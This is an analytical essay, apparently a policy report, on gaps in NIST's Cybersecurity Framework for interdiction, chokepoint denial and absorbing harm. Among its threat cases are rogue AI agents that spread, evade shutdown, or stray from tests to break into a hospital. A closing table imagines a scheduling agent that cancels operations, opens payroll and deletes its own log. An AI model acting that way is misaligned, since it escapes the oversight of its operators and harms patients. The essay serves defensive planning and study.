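An intruder has to get through every phase, so a defender who blocks one stops that attempt. Hutchins and colleagues sorted the defender's options in each phase under six verbs from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. This gave a grid of 42 cells, of which they filled 22. For example, patching software denies exploitation. A "tarpit", which greatly slows the intruder's connection, degrades command and control, and a honeypot, a decoy system, deceives an intruder who has reached the last phase.

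The column for "destroy" is empty, even though the framework borrowed its verbs from the military. All 22 entries are measures that a defender takes on its own network.

The matrix is nevertheless meant to raise the attacker's costs. Attackers reuse tools and servers because replacing them is expensive. If the defender learns to recognize a reused item, the attacker has to replace it before trying again. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, when they examined it, found a previously unknown exploit. In March the attackers used the same exploit but changed the packaging and the delivery servers, which got them past the earlier defenses but not the new ones. By June the defenders had measures in place from weaponization through command and control. All three attempts failed, and success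 would have cost the attackers more each time.

This argument may be weaker against AI. If an agent can write new malware for every attempt, a defender gains little from recognizing the old malware. The agent would still need servers, bank accounts and access to a powerful model, which it cannot produce by writing code, so recognizing or withholding these could become more useful.

The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since adapted the matrix for its customers. *Modifications for the cloud* replaces "destroy" with "respond" and adds the columns "contain" and "restore", because, AWS explains, security teams need to plan for intrusions that succeed. The changes bring the matrix closer to the CSF, which suggests that a company selling to ordinary organizations did not find a column about destroying attackers very useful. O'Reilly's practitioner handbook *Intelligence-Driven Incident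 Response* keeps "destroy" in its chapter on finishing off an intrusion, but the chapter's first heading is "Finishing Is Not Hacking Back".

### D3FEND and the domain takedown

MITRE, NIST's partner on the draft Profile, has a catalogue of defensive techniques called D3FEND, the counterpart of ATT&CK. SPARTA's *D3FEND Techniques* gives the full name as "Detection, Denial, and Disruption Framework Empowering Network Defense" and dates the catalogue's publication to 2021. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* counts over 200 techniques in seven groups, which MITRE calls tactics: Model, Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive, Evict and Restore.

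Among the tactics, Evict is the most likely to include interdiction. MITRE's *Evict* defines the tactic as removing an adversary from a computer network and lists 19 techniques, such as locking an account, deleting a file and shutting down a machine. Eighteen of them act on things a defender would normally find on its own systems. The other, Domain Registration Takedown, targets the attacker's infrastructure.

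A domain name is the readable part of an internet address, and a gang may register one so that its malware can find the server that controls it. MITRE's *Domain Registration Takedown* describes how a defender can have the name suspended. The defender looks up the domain in a public register to find a contact for reporting abuse, then files a formal takedown complaint with the company that registered the domain or hosts its records. The complaint must give evidence that the domain's owner has broken that company's terms and conditions.

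This counts as interdiction because the gang already has the domain and is using it. The hospital writes to a company, which enforces its own contract, so the hospital does not break into anything. An organization with no police powers can therefore have some effect on an attacker's infrastructure, although it has to persuade someone else to act and the gang may register another name the same day.

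One technique out of more than 200 is still very few, which may partly reflect how MITRE built the catalogue. MITRE's *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project* says the sources included more than 500 US patents on countermeasures, dating from 2001 to 2018. Companies tend to patent products they can sell to network owners, and there is no large market for products that attack other people's servers. D3FEND is therefore weak evidence that interdiction is unimportant, since its sources would have contained little of it whether or not it mattered.

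### Internal measures and response actions

The 2018 edition of the US military's doctrine on cyberspace operations, *JP 3-12*, separates routine security, which is directed at threats in general, from defensive operations, which respond to a specific threat that has breached the defenses or is about to. It divides defensive operations by whether they take place inside the defended network or beyond it.

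Internal defensive measures are actions the military takes inside the network it is defending, such as hunting for intruders, isolating machines, rerouting traffic and restoring systems. Most defensive operations are internal, and a standing order authorizes them in advance on the Department of Defense's own networks. DCDC, the military command that defends those networks, still uses the term "internal defensive measures".

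Response actions take place outside the defended network, without the permission of whoever owns the affected system. They need a separate military order, rules of engagement and measurable objectives. External countermeasures are normally nondestructive and typically affect the malicious activity rather than the machines behind it. Some response actions, however, amount to a use of force and physically damage an enemy's systems. Before using force, commanders have to consider how certain they are of the attacker's identity, how much damage the attacker has done or is likely to do, and whether open hostilities are under way or imminent.

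The three schemes line up with the CSF roughly as follows. The match is approximate, because they classify actions and the CSF classifies outcomes.

| CSF function | Lockheed Martin matrix | D3FEND | US military doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | None | None | None |
| Identify | None | Model | Routine security |
| Protect | Deny | Harden | Routine security |
| Detect | Detect | Detect | Routine security and internal defensive measures |
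| Respond | Disrupt, degrade | Isolate, Evict | Internal defensive measures |
| Recover | None | Restore | Internal defensive measures |
| No matching function | Deceive, destroy | Deceive, and domain takedowns from Evict | Response actions and offensive operations |

The bottom row lists what the functions, and therefore the Cyber Defense Matrix, leave out. Every entry except deception involves acting outside the defender's network. A hospital can run a honeypot on its own network, but deception is in this row because the CSF has no outcome for misleading an intruder. The CSF does cover detecting intruders, which a honeypot also does.

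The doctrine's reference to permission separates two kinds of action outside the defender's network. A registrar that suspends a gang's domain acts outside the hospital's network but controls the registration and has agreed to the suspension, whereas a military unit that disables a foreign server acts without the owner's permission. Objections to striking back mostly concern action without permission, but the CSF names neither kind of action.

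### Denying access, identity, computing power and money

The CSF does better on chokepoint denial. An attacker needs access, an identity that others will accept, computing power and often money. The Core has outcomes for withholding three of these four at points the organization controls.

| What the attacker needs | A point the hospital controls | Subcategories that cover it | A point someone else controls |
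|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its network and logins | PR.AA-03, PR.AA-05, PR.IR-01 | The network of a supplier that connects to the hospital |
| Identity | The accounts it issues | PR.AA-01, PR.AA-02 | Accounts at a cloud provider or a domain registrar |
| Computing power | Its own machines | PR.PS-05, PR.IR-01 | Rented servers and other victims' machines |
| Money | Whether it pays a ransom | None | Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges |

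PR.PS-05, under which an organization prevents unauthorized software from running, can also limit an AI agent's access to computing power. An agent that runs from a copy of a model's weights needs computers to run on, and each organization that achieves this outcome makes its own machines unavailable to the agent. One organization makes little difference to the total supply. But if most organizations with powerful computers did the same, the agent would find it much harder to get computing power, even though each organization had acted only to protect itself.

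The gap for money is odd, since refusing to pay a ransom is the only way of withholding money that is entirely up to the hospital. The leaders who set its "risk response options" under GV.RM-04 could rule out paying, but deciding to pay would also satisfy GV.RM-04, so it does not meet the strict test.

### A cloud provider and its customers

The difficulty with points that someone else controls is clearest with rented computing power. Suppose a gang wants to run its agent on servers rented from a cloud provider. Under PR.AA-02, an organization checks people's identities and ties them to their credentials, "based on the context of interactions". A provider that applies this to its customers, and turns away anyone who cannot prove their identity, protects itself from fraud and unpaid bills and also denies the gang an anonymous server. Checking identities is itself an act of withholding, so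 the Subcategory passes the strict test.

The provider may not check its customers carefully. NIST has organizations manage access "commensurate with the assessed risk of unauthorized access", and the provider would naturally assess the risk to itself. It would see a gang that rents a server through a shell company and pays on time as an authorized user, while most of the damage the gang does falls on people who are not the provider's customers.

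Suppose a thorough check costs the provider $5 per customer, saves it $3 in fraud, and spares future victims $50 in losses. The check has a net benefit of $48 overall, but the provider loses $2 per customer. A provider that followed the CSF conscientiously could therefore choose a cheaper check and still claim the outcome. GV.OC-02 has the provider consider the expectations of outside stakeholders, but nothing obliges it to include a hospital it has never heard of.

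The hospital can use GV.SC-05, under which an organization writes security requirements into its contracts with suppliers and other relevant third parties. It could reasonably require its own cloud provider to verify every customer, and if enough large customers demanded this, providers might change their practice. But the gang needs only one provider that does not verify its customers, and it can choose one with which the hospital has no contract.

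A law could close part of the gap without any change to the framework. If a government required cloud providers to verify their customers, the requirement would enter each provider's program through GV.OC-03, which covers understanding and managing legal obligations. The government, which can take victims' losses into account, would then decide how much checking is enough.

Customer verification suits cases where a human attacker has to rent the machines that run the agent. It would do nothing about machines the attacker has broken into. It also works badly against an agent that strays from its operator's instructions, because the operator is either a legitimate customer who would pass any check or the owner of the servers.

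### Evidence from payments for spam

Chokepoint denial works best where an attacker has few alternatives. The best-known evidence comes from a study of goods advertised by spam, *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for the resources that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam, traced the domain names and web hosting behind the advertised sites, and made more than 100 purchases to see who processed the payments and who shipped the goods.

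Payment was the bottleneck. A handful of banks processed the card payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. Domains and hosting were cheap and plentiful by comparison. A seller could replace a lost domain in minutes, but replacing a bank meant finding another one willing to take on a risky business.

*Priceless* (Damon McCoy and colleagues, 2012) then examined what happened when someone put pressure on that point. Brand owners commissioned test purchases to identify the sellers' banks, and complained to the card networks, whose rules bind the banks. When they targeted the complaints carefully and kept them up, sellers lost the ability to take card payments, and some gave up. Others looked for new banks or started screening customers to weed out test buyers.

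The brand owners and card networks were private companies, and none of them hacked anyone. The result also supports the idea that an attacker's supplies can be a better target than its equipment. But the brand owners had trademarks to enforce, and the card networks had rules that the sellers were breaking. A hospital that has just lost its records has no such standing with a cryptocurrency exchange.

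How far the finding applies to AI is uncertain. The spam sellers had to use the banking system because they needed ordinary customers to pay by card. A ransomware gang takes cryptocurrency, so the corresponding place to disrupt it is wherever it converts that into cash. An agent that has strayed from a test may not be seeking money, and its closest equivalent to the spammers' banks is probably the computing power it runs on. Whether that supply is as concentrated as the banks were depends on the size of the agent's model, because few companies can run the largest models but a great many machines can run a small one.

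### Who may strike back

A defender of NIST could reply that the CSF omits interdiction because most of its users are not allowed to do it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits breaking into other people's computers and deliberately damaging them. It exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a victim who hits back. It would make little sense for NIST to recommend that hospitals pursue an outcome that could get their staff prosecuted.

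Such a rule also has practical reasons behind it. Intruders often work through machines they have already compromised, and Hutchins and colleagues note that some want a victim's computer only as a stepping stone to others. A hospital that struck back at the address an attack came from might therefore disable a computer at another hospital. The military's requirements for response actions, including a separate order and careful limits on scope, exist for much the same reason. A hospital has no equivalent of the staff who prepare those orders and limits.

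*JP 3-12* divides the responsibility in a similar way. The owners of private networks are responsible for securing them. The armed forces can defend those networks, including by response actions, but only under a specific order and in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, so a hospital cannot plan on their help.

NIST wrote the CSF for organizations of every kind, including governments, and some of them have the authority to act against attackers. This is a weak objection to leaving such action out of the functions, because the framework doesn't try to describe any organization's mission. A police force uses the CSF to manage the risk to its own computers and case files. Arresting gangs is its mission, and the framework leaves that out just as it leaves out surgery for a hospital.

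The reply is less convincing for action that is legal. Any organization may ask a registrar to suspend a malicious domain, report a server to the company that hosts it, or refuse to pay a ransom. With a court's approval, a private company can go further and act against an attacker's servers itself. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order to act against the servers of TrickBot, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control).

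An organization could do all of this under the existing Subcategories on notification and response plans, but their wording doesn't prompt it to. NIST could fix that without changing the functions, for instance by adding an Implementation Example about reporting an attacker's domains and servers to the companies that supply them. This would be a much smaller change than adding a seventh function, and it would cover most of what a hospital could lawfully do.

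### A botnet that came back

Governments, unlike hospitals, have the authority to act against attackers, but doing so does not always end the threat. Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers, and many ransomware attacks began with an Emotet infection. Europol announced that authorities from eight countries took control of its servers in January 2021. In April, they made the remaining infected machines delete the malware.

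Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown. TrickBot, which had survived the 2020 action against it, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it had infected. Emotet's operators had lost their servers but kept their skills and business contacts.

In the military doctrine of *JP 3-12*, destroying a target means denying its use completely and irreparably, but only for the span of a conflict, because an enemy with enough time and resources can rebuild many targets. By that standard, the Emotet takedown was closer to what the doctrine calls disruption, which is complete but temporary. Ten months without Emotet presumably spared many victims, and one botnet's return does not show that takedowns generally fail. It does show why an organization still needs working defenses after someone else has struck at its attacker, as the hospital would have in November 2021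 whether or not it had heard about the January takedown.

An AI agent might recover faster than a gang or not at all. If its operator shuts it down, nobody is left to rebuild it. If copies of it are running on unmonitored machines, the agent could survive the seizure of most of them and start again without recruiting anyone.

### What RAND says it would cost to fight a rogue AI

The case for interdiction should be strongest when an AI has no operator, because nobody can simply switch it off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, a US research organization, Vermeer (2025) assumed an AI outside human control that had spread, or was about to spread, worldwide and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for technical responses that would work globally and that the United States could perhaps carry out alone and at short notice.

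| Option | What it is meant to do | Main doubts | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonations in space | Damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings shield the equipment inside them, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it | Massive damage to power and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | The internet is highly redundant, and a capable AI might find other routes | Massive economic harm and disruption of industrial control, finance, public safety and other services |
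| Specialized AI tools | Compete with the AI for computing power, or hunt it down and remove it | Such tools are speculative and might not be a match for it | A risk that the tools escape control themselves |

Vermeer doesn't put a dollar figure on any of these, but he does estimate how many weapons the first would take. A single detonation produces a pulse near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would have to recover after each detonation before the next. The launches would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Even a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centers, the most likely targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings.

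Shutting down the internet would only contain the AI, whichever method was used. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, and they would have to organize that work without the internet. Vermeer considers attacks on the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, as well as physically cutting cables and exchange points. Attacking the address system looks feasible because nine of the 12 organizations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But the system mainly serves people, who prefer names to numbers, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

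Vermeer considers the AI tools relatively more likely to work. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would have an advantage because its makers could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might be impossible to control.

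Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention more important. His conclusion weakens the case for the most extreme form of interdiction but has little bearing on more ordinary kinds. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers or separating networks, which he expects to be critical parts of any overall strategy. He also argues that partners who had planned together beforehand would have better options than a government acting alone in a crisis. The CSF partly covers such planning in ID.IM-02, which includes exercises with suppliers and other relevant third parties.

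A government also has to know what it is fighting before it strikes. RAND ran an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials advising the president about a global cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that investigators had attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. An attack by a foreign government calls for a very different response from an accident at an AI company, and striking the wrong party could start a second crisis.

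Chokepoint denial depends less on knowing whether the attacker is a person or an AI. A registrar can suspend a domain on proof that it is serving malware, and a cloud provider can refuse a customer who offers no identification, without either finding out which was behind it.

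## The view that the functions restore systems but say too little about absorbing harm

Absorbing harm doesn't require the defender to know who or what is attacking, so it is an attractive defense against an AI agent of unknown origin. Resilience engineers, who design systems to keep working under stress, think defenders pay too little attention to it. Their argument, applied to the CSF, is that the framework covers keeping attackers out and restoring what they damaged, but has little about how to keep operating during an attack.

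Critics who hold this view usually object to something broader than the CSF, the habit of finding weaknesses and fixing them one at a time. Linkov and Kott (2018), two researchers at US Army laboratories, argue in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* that this approach cannot keep up with attackers, because threats change quickly and a failure can spread between systems through links their designers never noticed. Each further reduction in risk also tends to cost more than the last. Past some point, they suggest, an organization should accept the remaining risk and spend its money on coping with attacks that succeed. They only sketch this trade-off, without data, so an organization could not use it to find that point.

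### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience originally meant springing back. According to *System Resilience*, an article in SEBoK, a reference wiki for systems engineers, that sense best fits a material that returns to its shape after bending, and for engineered systems the word can also mean maintaining a capability during a disruption. In a 2012 report on disasters, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, broadly defined a resilient community as one that can prepare for, absorb, recover from and more successfully adapt to adverse events.

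Security writers use both senses of resilience, sometimes in the same work. Linkov and Kott start from a definition much like the National Academies', then narrow it when they compare systems. Suppose two hospitals suffer the same unexpected attack. If service falls to 40 percent of normal at one and to 70 percent at the other, they would call the second more robust. If it falls to 40 percent at both but returns sooner at one, they would call that one more resilient. Under this narrower definition, absorbing harm is part of robustness. They add that the two need to be studied together, because a system that lacks robustness often fails beyond recovery.

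Recover is a fair name for resilience if resilience means only springing back. In the broader sense, recovery is one of resilience's four parts, and an organization that treats it as all of resilience may prepare to repair its systems without preparing to work while they are down. NIST doesn't make this mistake, since it uses the word "resilience" in the Core only under Protect. But an executive who knows only the names of the six Functions would probably look for resilience under Recover, and would find eight Subcategories about restoring systems and keeping people informed during the restoration.

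### Techniques for withstanding an attack

NIST has published detailed guidance on absorption outside the CSF, in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021). The guidance, also known as SP 800-160 Volume 2 Revision 1, was written with MITRE. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get in and stay for a long time. Its four goals are to anticipate trouble, withstand it, recover from it and adapt to predicted changes. Withstanding means continuing essential functions despite an attack or a failure, which is close to what consequence absorption means here.

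The guidance describes three strategies for withstanding damage. An organization can absorb the damage, accepting harm to some parts of a system while limiting the effect on the rest. It can deflect the damage to other parts or other systems. Or it can discard a damaged part and either replace it or do without it. The guidance also lists 14 techniques that each serve one or more of its goals. A hospital might use four of them to keep its wards open.

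| Technique | What the hospital does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Keeps ventilators and laboratory machines on a separate network from email | Some links between the networks may have escaped notice |
| Redundancy | Runs a second server with the patient records | The same malware can disable both servers if they are identical |
| Diversity | Runs different software on the second server | Staff have to maintain two systems, and the added complexity can cause failures of its own |
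| Non-persistence | Rebuilds its workstations every night from a clean copy | An intruder can break in again the next day |

Redundancy and diversity show why a hospital can't adopt every technique. Linkov and Kott warn that identical spares fail together, while using different ones makes a system harder to understand and therefore to repair. Ross and colleagues accept that nobody can use all 14 techniques at once and leave each organization to choose.

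Eight of the 14 techniques, including redundancy, diversity and non-persistence, work even if the attack is not detected, whereas the Respond function covers only detected incidents. If an agent disabled the main records server in a way that looked like an ordinary fault, the hospital's second server could still take over while staff investigated the wrong cause. Segmentation works without detection only if the hospital divides its network beforehand rather than waiting for an alarm.

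### Stages of resilience and the six functions

The National Academies' four stages and NIST's four goals line up closely with each other, and less closely with the functions.

| National Academies' stage | Goal in SP 800-160 | In the hospital | Nearest CSF functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and plan | Anticipate | Staff write a paper procedure and practice it | Govern, Identify and Protect |
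| Absorb | Withstand | Wards work on paper while the records system is down | Protect, with some help from Respond |
| Recover | Recover | Technicians restore the records | Recover |
| Adapt | Adapt | The hospital redesigns its network to meet new threats | Identify (improvement) and Govern (oversight) |

Only "Recover" appears by name in all three lists. The CSF has no separate function for absorption, but that is not a gap in itself, because the CSF also has none for preparation or adaptation and covers both well.

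Detect has no row of its own because the four stages come from work on disasters such as floods, which people can notice without software. Ross and colleagues point out that resilience engineering usually assumes someone can detect a disruption, whereas a skilled intruder may go unnoticed for months or years, so they include monitoring among their techniques. On detection, the CSF is better suited to dealing with attackers than the older definition of resilience is.

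A matrix that Linkov and others published in 2013 allows a finer comparison. *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems* (Collier, Panwar and colleagues, 2015), a chapter that Linkov and Kott co-wrote, describes the matrix. Its columns are the four stages, and its rows are the physical equipment, the information about it, the decisions people make, and the way they organize and communicate. The 2013 version filled the 16 cells with 49 measures.

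The absorption column includes using spare equipment to continue service, getting data to decision-makers, concentrating effort on critical services, and reaching the right experts. The CSF has a similar outcome for each, but they are spread across four functions. PR.IR-03, on resilience mechanisms, is the closest to using spare equipment. Under DE.AE-06, an organization gives staff information about adverse events; under ID.AM-05, it ranks its assets by importance; and under RS.MA-01, it coordinates its response with relevant third parties. A hospital could achieve these last three outcomes and have well-informed staff but no spare equipment, so its ability to absorb harm depends mostly on PR.IR-03.

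### Does any Subcategory cover absorption?

Under the strict test, a Subcategory covers consequence absorption only if achieving its outcome directly keeps essential services running while an attack partly succeeds. Five Subcategories contribute to this.

| Subcategory | In the hospital | Does it keep services running during an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| PR.IR-03: mechanisms achieve resilience requirements "in normal and adverse situations" | A standby records server | Yes, if the requirement is a minimum level of service. No, if it is only a deadline for restoring the system |
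| PR.IR-04: the organization maintains enough capacity to ensure availability | Spare servers and network connections | Yes, against attacks that use up capacity, such as a flood of requests |
| PR.DS-11: it makes, protects, maintains and tests backups | Daily copies of patient records | No, unless staff can read the copies while the main system is down |
| GV.OC-04: it understands and communicates the critical services that outsiders depend on | A list headed by emergency care | No, but it identifies which services to keep running |
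| GV.RM-02: it states how much risk it will accept | A rule that emergency care may never fall below half its capacity | No, but it defines a tolerable level |

PR.IR-04 passes for one kind of attack, but PR.IR-03 is harder to judge. A hospital could achieve PR.IR-03 by requiring only that its records be restored within two days and meeting that deadline with good backups, even if its emergency department stayed closed in the meantime. Containment failed the test for interdiction for similar reasons. But most readers would take "adverse situations" in PR.IR-03 to include an attack in progress, so it seems fairer to count it as partial coverage.

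The Framework addresses absorbing harm better than interdiction, which no Subcategory covers, but less well than chokepoint denial. It falls short because no Subcategory plainly calls for an organization to keep its essential services above a stated level during an incident. The organization has to set that target itself by combining GV.OC-04, which covers which services are essential, with GV.RM-02, which covers how much loss is acceptable.

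Paper charts don't fit neatly under these outcomes. PR.IR-03 and PR.IR-04 belong to the Category Technology Infrastructure Resilience, and paper forms are not technology infrastructure. They probably fit best under ID.IM-04, which covers response plans and "other cybersecurity plans that affect operations". But that outcome covers only the plan, and a ward also needs forms on hand and nurses who have used them before.

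Absorption can also conflict with containment. Linkov and Kott give the example of an operator who finds malware on a computer and disconnects it. This is normally sensible, but it makes matters worse if other parts of the system need that computer to cope with the damage. In the hospital, the infected machine might hold the medication lists that wards use when the main system is down. Ross and colleagues observe that even when an attack has disrupted nothing, defenders may cause a disruption by removing suspect components. A security team could therefore achieve RS.MI-01 by containing an incident quickly, yet cause an outage that patients notice.

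### NIST's reply

NIST can fairly answer that it did consider how systems absorb harm. It describes Protect as lowering the impact of adverse events as well as their likelihood, and lists maintaining the "continuity of mission-essential functions" among the uses of the CSF's outcomes. Several Protect Subcategories besides those on resilience also lower impact. PR.AA-05, for instance, limits staff access to what their work requires, so a stolen password exposes fewer records.

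NIST can also point to SP 800-160, which Ross and colleagues expect some people to apply while working with the CSF. A hospital could take its outcome from PR.IR-03 and its techniques from SP 800-160, much as it takes outcomes from the Core and controls from SP 800-53. Keeping the techniques out of the Core fits NIST's decision not to prescribe actions.

This reply answers the objection that the CSF omits absorption, but it is weaker against the objection that the CSF gives absorption too little emphasis. Reducing impact is a broader aim than continuing to operate. Encrypting patient records, for example, reduces the harm if someone steals them but doesn't keep a ward running. Only two of Protect's 22 Subcategories are directly about continuing to operate. The draft Cyber AI Profile gives neither PR.IR-03 nor backups top priority against attackers who use AI, so an organization that worked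 in order of priority could spend several years' budget before it reached either.

### A loss of 12 service-hours

Absorption matters separately from recovery because the two reduce a loss in different ways. Suppose an attack cuts the hospital's service to 40 percent of normal for 10 hours, and service then climbs back to normal at a steady rate over another 20 hours. If a service-hour is one hour of normal service, the hospital loses 6 service-hours in the first 10 hours, because it loses 60 percent of each hour. It loses an average of 30 percent of each hour over the next 20, which is another 6 service-hours, for a total of 12.

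| Case | Lost while service is at its lowest | Lost during the return | Total service-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service falls to 40% and takes 20 hours to return | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | ½ × 20 × 0.6 = 6 | 12 |
| The return takes 10 hours | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3 | 9 |
| Service falls only to 70% | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | ½ × 20 × 0.3 = 3 | 6 |
| Both improvements | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | ½ × 10 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 4.5 |

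Halving the return time cuts the loss from 12 to 9. Holding service at 70 percent cuts it to 6, because the improvement applies from the first hour. If service returned instantly after the 10 hours, the hospital would also lose 6. Faster recovery could shorten the initial outage too, and a hospital that halved both periods would lose 6. The example shows that a hospital can improve absorption or recovery without changing the other. It doesn't show that absorption is always the better investment, since that depends on what each improvement costs.

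Collier and colleagues describe a way of scoring such a curve. The resilience score is the average level of service over a fixed period, and the lowest point is what some researchers call robustness. Over 30 hours, the four cases have resilience scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. Their robustness scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, so the faster return does not affect robustness. The resilience score also depends on the period chosen. Over 100 hours, the first case would have a high score of 0.88, even though the hospital spent 10 hours at 40 percent of its normal service.

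An average also doesn't show whether service fell below a critical level. Suppose the emergency department must close when service is below 50 percent. It would close for 13 hours and 20 minutes in the first case and for 11 hours and 40 minutes with the faster return. If service never fell below 70 percent, the department would not close at all. For a patient with a heart attack, whether the department is open probably matters more than the total number of service-hours.

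Some evidence favors concentrating on recovery. Collier and colleagues report on a computer model by Alexander Ganin and others, in which the parts of a network depended on supplies from other parts and some of them failed. How long a failed part took to return affected the resilience score more than adding spare supply links did. Spare links helped a great deal only if the network could also switch to them easily. For a hospital, this may mean that paper forms are of little use to nurses who have never practiced with them. The model was an illustration on an artificial network, so it cannot settle how a real hospital should divide its budget.

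### Returning to a trusted state

The Recover function assumes that the organization has a trustworthy state to return to and can tell when it has reached it. The organization checks the integrity of its backups before using them (RC.RP-03), checks the restored systems and confirms that they are operating normally (RC.RP-05), and declares the end of recovery according to set criteria (RC.RP-06). These steps suit recovery from a brief attack after the attacker has left.

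They are harder to achieve against an intruder who stays. If the hospital keeps its backups for 90 days and the intruder got in 120 days before anyone noticed, every backup was made while the intruder was inside. An integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered a backup since the hospital made it, but not that the system was clean at the time. The hospital could reinstall its software from the makers' originals and take only the patient records from the backup. That would remove most hidden programs, but not false entries in the records. Ross and colleagues describe intruders who compromise the hardware, or the tools that developers use to build software, so that even a fresh installation might not be clean.

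Confirming normal operation has the same weakness, because a patient intruder keeps everything looking normal. If the hospital ends recovery once its systems work and its monitoring raises no alerts, it can do so with an intruder still hidden in its network. In NIST's defense, RC.RP-06 ends only the recovery, so monitoring continues under Detect and the organization can start the process again.

Ross and colleagues say that restoration can proceed in steps, and that the difficult question at each step is how far to trust what has been restored. An attacker may exploit the confusion during restoration to establish a new foothold. Ross and colleagues also note that an organization can use its recovery strategies without having detected anything. For example, a hospital that rebuilds its workstations every night removes some intruders it never knew about. Under the CSF, by contrast, recovery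 begins when the response process initiates it (RC.RP-01), so an unnoticed intruder never triggers it.

Regularly rebuilding systems may be less effective against an AI agent than against a person. A person who has to break in again every morning loses time and may give up, while an agent could easily repeat the same steps until the hospital closed the way in.

A faster return also helps less when attacks repeat, because the next attack cuts the benefit short. Suppose the attacker strikes the hospital in the first case every 20 hours, so that it never gets back to normal. Each time, service falls to 40 percent for 10 hours, then climbs for 10 hours, reaching only 70 percent before the next attack. The hospital loses 10.5 service-hours in each cycle. With the faster return it would lose 9, a saving of 14 percent, compared with 25 percent after a single attack. If service never fell below 70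 percent, it would lose 5.25, which is still a saving of half.

That calculation assumes that the hospital's fallback survives every attack. Linkov and Kott warn that an adversary may tailor its methods to defeat absorption and recovery, and they recommend war games to test how well these would hold up. An attacker who noticed that the hospital relied on a standby server would probably attack that server next. Linkov and Kott also propose partly autonomous software agents that would limit damage and begin repairs, and they expect malware to search for those agents, which would have to hide. Malware cannot reach paper charts, but the charts are slow to use and nurses cannot search them.

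### Harm to people outside the organization

The outcomes that bear on absorbing harm cover people outside the hospital only in terms of what they depend on it for. GV.OC-04 covers services that "external stakeholders depend on or expect from the organization", which includes emergency care for the hospital's patients. The Risk Assessment Category also mentions risk to individuals, but its outcomes concern understanding and prioritizing that risk. None of them sets a limit on the harm outsiders may suffer while the hospital copes with an attack.

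Ross and colleagues go slightly further by asking engineers to consider consequences that sometimes include harm to other people, such as those whose personal data is stolen or whose surroundings are damaged when critical infrastructure fails. They also observe that a measure at one level usually reduces risk at the next level up, so a more resilient records system should make a hospital more reliable, which should in turn benefit its region.

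That does not always follow, because an organization can withstand an attack by passing its effects on to someone else. A hospital that sends its ambulances elsewhere may keep its own wards within tolerable limits and record a small loss of service, while patients at the next hospital wait twice as long. Those patients never depended on the first hospital, so neither GV.OC-04 nor the first hospital's service-hours would cover them.

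## The view that an AI agent acting on its own is a different kind of incident

An AI company can also harm outsiders if one of its agents strays from a test and breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The hospital has suffered an intrusion, which the CSF has outcomes for handling. The company's problem is less familiar because it has no attacker to keep out. The intruder is software that the company runs and can switch off, and the company may want to use the same agent again the following week.

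In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were "any different". NIST, the NSA and CISA partly answered on 16 October 2026, when they published ten voluntary "key practices" for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices build on CSF 2.0 and SP 800-61 Revision 3 rather than replacing them. NIST presents the practices as a step toward a White House recommendation to incorporate AI incidents into existing response doctrine.

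The practices are mainly for organizations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA particularly has in mind advanced agents that are not yet public and have "reduced safeguards". The practices can also apply to organizations that merely deploy agents, such as a hospital that uses one to schedule operations.

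### The definition, clause by clause

The agencies call the new kind of event an "SI control incident". National Law Review gives the full definition.

| Words of the definition | What they mean | Example: a hospital's scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| "one or more SI agents" | Any AI agent, weak or strong, alone or in a group | It qualifies, though nobody would call it superintelligent |
| "significant uninstructed actions" | Something important that neither the operator nor an attacker directed | It cancels operations to shorten the waiting list |
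| "compromise" | A limit gives way | It tries to open the payroll system and succeeds |
| "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" | Unwritten limits count as well as written ones | It messages patients' relatives, which nobody had thought to forbid |
| "imposed by the operator" | The limits are those of whoever runs the agent | The hospital runs it, so the hospital's limits count |
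| "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight" | The agent leaves its task or escapes supervision | It keeps to scheduling but deletes its own log |

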